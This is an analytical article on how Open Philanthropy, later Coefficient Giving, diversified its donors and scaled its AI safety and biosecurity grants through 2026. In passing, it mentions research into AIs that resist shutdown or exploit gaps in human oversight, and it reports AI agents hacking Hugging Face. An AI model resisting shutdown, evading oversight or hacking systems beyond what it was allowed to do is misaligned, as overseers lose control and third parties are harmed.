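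Both accounts can be true. Berger had promised in the March 2024 review, before the exits, to try a fund with several donors, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had always hoped to serve other donors. But the June post also invited applications to lead a new partnerships team, and the team's first director started that December. The exits probably made this long-standing ambition urgent.

The omission still matters because someone who read only the annual reviews would not learn that the main donor had withdrawn from any area. The March 2025 review acknowledges that the mix of grants no longer reflects the leadership's "unconstrained recommendations", but attributes this to the growing number of donors with different preferences, even though Good Ventures had imposed the most controversial constraint of the year.

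### Money from other donors

The promised fund became the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning in poorer countries. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it recounted that a donor who had worked with the organisation before had independently chosen lead as a priority and suggested a pooled fund. The fund therefore did not result from Good Ventures' exits. By March 2025 it had raised $104 million to spend over four years, and by November it had over $125 million from twelve partners, including the Gates Foundation. Some of the money came from Good Ventures.

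Philanthropists had previously spent $10–15 million a year on lead in these countries. The original $104 million alone adds $26 million a year, more than doubling the total.

A pooled fund takes more work to set up than advice to a single donor, because staff must agree a plan and recruit partners. Once it exists, programme officers can decide quickly, and a charity can apply in one place instead of approaching many donors. The donors also share the staff, and Anna McKelvey, who gives to the lead fund with her husband, a co-founder of the payments company Square, says they "don't have to compete for that talent".

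Open Philanthropy also let donors add money to a single programme or ask for advice on particular grants. The Livelihood Impact Fund, for example, agreed to help expand a new programme on economic growth in poorer countries, so Open Philanthropy evidently made exceptions to its default against new causes. The partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. In March of that year it typically advised donors who wanted to give at least $1 million a year, and by November the threshold was $250,000.

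Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024, about 15% of the total. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, or about a fifth of the total, according to Coefficient Giving. Total giving rose by more than $300 million between the two years, and most of the increase came from Good Ventures.

The new money also did little for GCR work, the area where Berger had been most worried in June 2024 about relying on one donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

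Tuna said in an Associated Press interview, carried by the Chronicle, that most of these partners were not effective altruists. This fits Moskovitz's view that some donors would give more readily to less unusual causes. It doesn't refute Habryka's view, because the donors he had in mind were drawn to the unusual causes and often give through other organisations.

The next wave of donors may be more interested in AI. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Berger said he had basically no idea how much the new donors would give. Their money would make Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple, but if most of them got rich at the same few AI companies, their wealth could shrink at the same time.

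### A new name and a less complete record

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that many outsiders saw the old name as synonymous with Good Ventures, and that people often confused the organisation with better-known ones. In the new name, "co" refers to working with donors and grantees, and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness. The name also refers to the mathematical term for a number that multiplies another, because the organisation hopes to multiply what donors achieve.

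The word "Open" had also become awkward. In 2014 it stood partly for unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote publicly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. They found this did not scale well as the organisation grew.

When Open Philanthropy changed its name, its programmes became funds that any large donor can join. Each fund has its own page, which lists the contributors who agree to be named and a selection of featured grants. These selections replaced the central grants database, which Berger had already called increasingly inaccurate in March 2025. He said it left out other donors' grants because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for them or have people confuse them with Good Ventures' grants. The grants it did include almost entirely duplicated Good Ventures' own database.

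Outsiders can look up much of what Good Ventures pays for, but they have no comparable record of the fifth of funding that comes from other donors. This makes it hard to find out what happened to the areas Good Ventures left. For instance, if Coefficient Giving's staff found another donor for research on wild animals, the grant might not appear in any public list.

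## AI safety grants from "too slow" to over $1 billion a year

Berger's March 2024 plan to roughly double GCR spending required more grantmakers as well as more money. Berger wrote that GCR grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 but the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each handled about three and a half times as much money. Interest in AI risk then surged, creating more opportunities than the team could look into. Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly.

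Open Philanthropy was especially short of new senior people. Until January 2024, the four most senior leaders of its global catastrophic risks (GCR) programmes had all been there for at least five years. Berger nearly missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, an early employee who came back to manage all the GCR work, because he didn't know Lempel was thinking of moving until a colleague told him. In 2023, GCR grants barely grew while staff ran a large hiring round. Berger expected the round to bring in ten to fifteen people and worried that too many of them would be junior.

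### Was staff time really the limit?

One reader on the EA Forum thought the doubling plan was "far too conservative" for AI. The reader guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would mean at most $300 million, less than 2% of the $20 billion or more that the donors could in principle spend. Meanwhile, many of the people who had thought most about the question expected transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, within ten years.

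A staff member replied that spending was low mainly because Open Philanthropy had too few staff, and asked readers to encourage people to apply. Another reply pointed out that Open Philanthropy could also grant more money per hour of staff time. It took about two years to do this on a large scale.

Good projects were scarce too. In a separate forum discussion, someone guessed that Open Philanthropy had one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety. Favaloro, who was building a new team for this work, agreed that a lack of technical grantmakers had been a constraint. But he added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The two shortages probably made each other worse, since researchers have little reason to plan a large project if the main funder has hardly anyone to assess it.

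### "Too slow"

In the March 2025 review, Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024 and admitted that this pace was too slow. About $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do on their own. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to check whether AI could help people launch cyberattacks or create pandemics.

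Hiring was part of the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with technical experience to replace her, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro in late 2024.

The other part was a misjudgement. Earlier technical grants had disappointed Berger and his colleagues, and they were slow to see that better AI was making this research more productive. When models were weak, researchers could do little more than theorise about an AI that resists shutdown or exploits gaps in human oversight. By 2024, researchers could look for early signs of such behaviour in real models and test countermeasures.

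Berger thought Open Philanthropy had probably made a similar mistake with information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a trained AI model. Staff had recognised early that this mattered, but in recent years nobody had been clearly responsible for it.

To catch up, Favaloro's team opened a request for proposals for at least $40 million in grants over a few months. In its *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy asked for safety techniques that would work on AI agents near human level, and for others that might still work on systems far beyond it. Topics ranged from attacks on AI systems to ways of seeing what happens inside them. A companion guide, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), described 21 research areas and marked which ones the team favoured and which would face a high bar.

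### A disappointing year for AI policy

Open Philanthropy also launched its first request for proposals on AI governance and policy in 2024, covering six subjects. It hoped to keep the request open indefinitely but said it might have to pause it if there were too few staff to assess applications.

Berger called the year's progress on policy disappointing. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers and required AI developers to assess risks before releasing their systems. A much-discussed series of forums in the US Senate led to no meaningful legislation, and a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged. He understood why some people would resist regulation when the stakes were rising and AI had done little visible harm, but he hadn't predicted so much organised opposition.

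He wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overstepping. In a footnote, he wrote that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents, and that opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging. The head of an American AI policy group drew almost the opposite lesson, arguing that the field employs three researchers for every advocate and that good proposals fail without people to draft bills and lobby for them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring safety measures from large AI developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

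Open Philanthropy's spending on governance is hard to establish because neither the main text of the reviews nor the totals Coefficient Giving published later include a figure for it.

### What the AI totals include

Coefficient Giving reported in its March 2026 letter that its technical AI safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. The wider AI and biosecurity figures come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post by Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president.

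| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| AI and biosecurity combined | $198 million | $416 million | over $1.15 billion |

Berger's "roughly $50 million" for 2024 and the later $46 million figure both cover technical research, while the $168 million also covers security and field-building. If the $168 million includes the whole $46 million, funding for other AI work grew by a factor of 1.6, from $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025. Funding for technical research grew faster, by a factor of 3.4, which fits Berger's view that Open Philanthropy had fallen behind in this area.

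Field-building had been a priority from the start, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses in the letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

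### Did GCR spending double?

By the combined figures, GCR spending slightly more than doubled in one year, whereas Berger had given a timeframe of "the next few years". The comparison is rough because there is no starting figure. If GCR's usual share of about 30% held in 2022, it received roughly $195 million that year, and Berger said 2023 was not much higher. GCR spending may therefore have been flat until 2024, with almost all the growth in 2025.

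The categories may also be incomplete. In describing the AI total, Oehlsen mentions technical safety, security and field-building but not governance, and smaller GCR programmes such as forecasting may also be missing. If the missing work received $50 million in both years, the total would have risen from $248 million to $466 million, an increase of 88%, which is still roughly a doubling.

Outsiders can't check whether Berger also kept his promise not to lower the bar. Oehlsen says her team still rejects many good proposals, but she doesn't say whether the bar has changed since 2024.

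### How the 2026 total passed $1 billion

In the March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Starting a new organisation takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, and he was willing to accept slower growth in 2026 if it led to more in 2027 and 2028. By May, however, the AI teams' job advertisement put the year's AI grants from Good Ventures at around $1 billion. Oehlsen reported in September that Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

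Berger also writes in the letter that he had changed his mind about AI. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and each time it continued. People who expected human-level AI soon had made better predictions than he had. He mentions METR, a research group that estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it more than half the time. METR was struggling to continue the measurements because its tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Berger now treats rapid progress as the most likely outcome, though he notes that extrapolating recent trends this way can also drive bubbles.

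Oehlsen also expects powerful AI sooner than she used to. Her other reason for speeding up is that grantees need to prepare for money from new donors, which is also a reason for the growth in GHW.

Her team made this possible by using less staff time per dollar granted. Favaloro's team had already simplified approvals for the 2025 RFP, and in spring 2026 Oehlsen's colleagues led a project to speed up grantmaking more widely. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

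The grants also became much larger. Most of the GCR grants over $20 million that the organisation has ever made date from 2026. Recent examples include:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This single grant, the organisation's largest ever for AI safety, exceeds all its technical AI safety giving in 2025.
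- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab that had received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than twice what Epoch received in the previous four years.

If multi-year grants count in full when staff commit the money, the totals overstate how fast grantees' annual budgets are growing. Epoch's grant, for instance, comes to about $23 million a year.

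### Why staff time still matters

Oehlsen says staff time is still the main obstacle. In March 2026, Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they distributed $1 billion a year between them, each would handle an average of $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to distribute because there are too few grantmakers.

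Some of the people Coefficient Giving wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and they see safety work there as about as valuable as working at Coefficient Giving. The organisation also lost three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers in 2025, including Cotra. The May advertisement offered new grantmakers the chance to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, but so few people applied that the organisation extended the deadline.

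One commenter found this hard to understand, and named five organisations, including MATS and METR, that they thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, brings in temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of work, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

A senior grantmaker replied that an organisation may want money from other funders, may need more money only for work below the funding bar, or may be waiting for staff to assess it. He also expected new staff on his team to spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. The AI teams had already closed one request for proposals to make time for this. The staff shortage therefore comes partly from choosing to do more of the most time-consuming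 kind of grantmaking. Oehlsen's team expanded that work in September with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

### Speed and scrutiny

The case for faster decisions depends on how much harm a bad grant does. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year. At 40 hours per grant, the grantmaker can make 40 grants, of which 70% succeed. At 20 hours per grant, the grantmaker can make 80, but only 60% succeed.

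| Hours per grant | Grants | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 20 | 80 | 48 | 32 |

Working faster adds 20 successes and 20 failures in this invented example. That is worthwhile if the average failure, counting the money spent on it, does less harm than the average success does good. This is more likely when money is plentiful and good projects are urgent.

A failed grant can do damage beyond the money lost, however, as Wytham Abbey did. A commenter on the May advertisement argued that the organisation's old grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight, and that Coefficient Giving should publicly examine what went wrong.

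The policy group head who wanted more advocates also criticised how AI safety funders choose grants. According to this critic, funders use no written scoring criteria for most governance applications, so applicants don't know what standard they must meet and funders can't easily check their own judgement. The five largest institutional funders received a draft of the criticism in advance, and their corrections reportedly did not change its main point. The critic's group depended on donors of this kind, so the critic wasn't neutral.

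Scoring rubrics would probably suit a lobbying group better than a new research organisation whose best results nobody can predict. But the criticism points to a real weakness, since a funder of AI policy research may never find out which papers helped. Staff who check less before making a grant have more reason to check afterwards, and Oehlsen's post describes no plan to do so.

Redwood is one sign that earlier grants built useful expertise. In July 2026 a group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for software developers, and Redwood was one of two main outside organisations OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that the early AI bets "look quite prescient". But Open Philanthropy made those grants under its older, slower process, so they can't show how well the new one works.

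### How much Coefficient Giving will give in 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 add up to more than the $2 billion that Smith reported it was on track to give. It committed over $1 billion to AI, over $150 million to biosecurity and $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, for a total of more than $2.15 billion before counting any money for farm animals, science or housing.

Timing is the most likely explanation. By 30 November, only about $373 million had gone to grants that GiveWell recommended in 2026, according to Reid. Counting that amount instead of the full $1 billion reduces the sum to about $1.5 billion, which leaves nearly $500 million for everything else.

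Berger also told Smith in late August that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in the previous year. If he meant all of 2025, that would be more than $2 billion, but he may have been comparing the same months of each year.

Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that later growth in AI safety funding depends heavily on the AI companies going public. The article's figure of $40 billion a year is Berger's rough estimate of new giving to all causes by donors at Anthropic and OpenAI, not a forecast for Coefficient Giving. The estimate assumes these donors will have $370 billion to give and will spend 10% of it each year.

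Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. One person Chen consulted passed on an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that the chance of such a fall was 10%, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding might matter less in that case, but organisations such as Epoch, which is roughly tripling its capacity, would still need to pay their staff.
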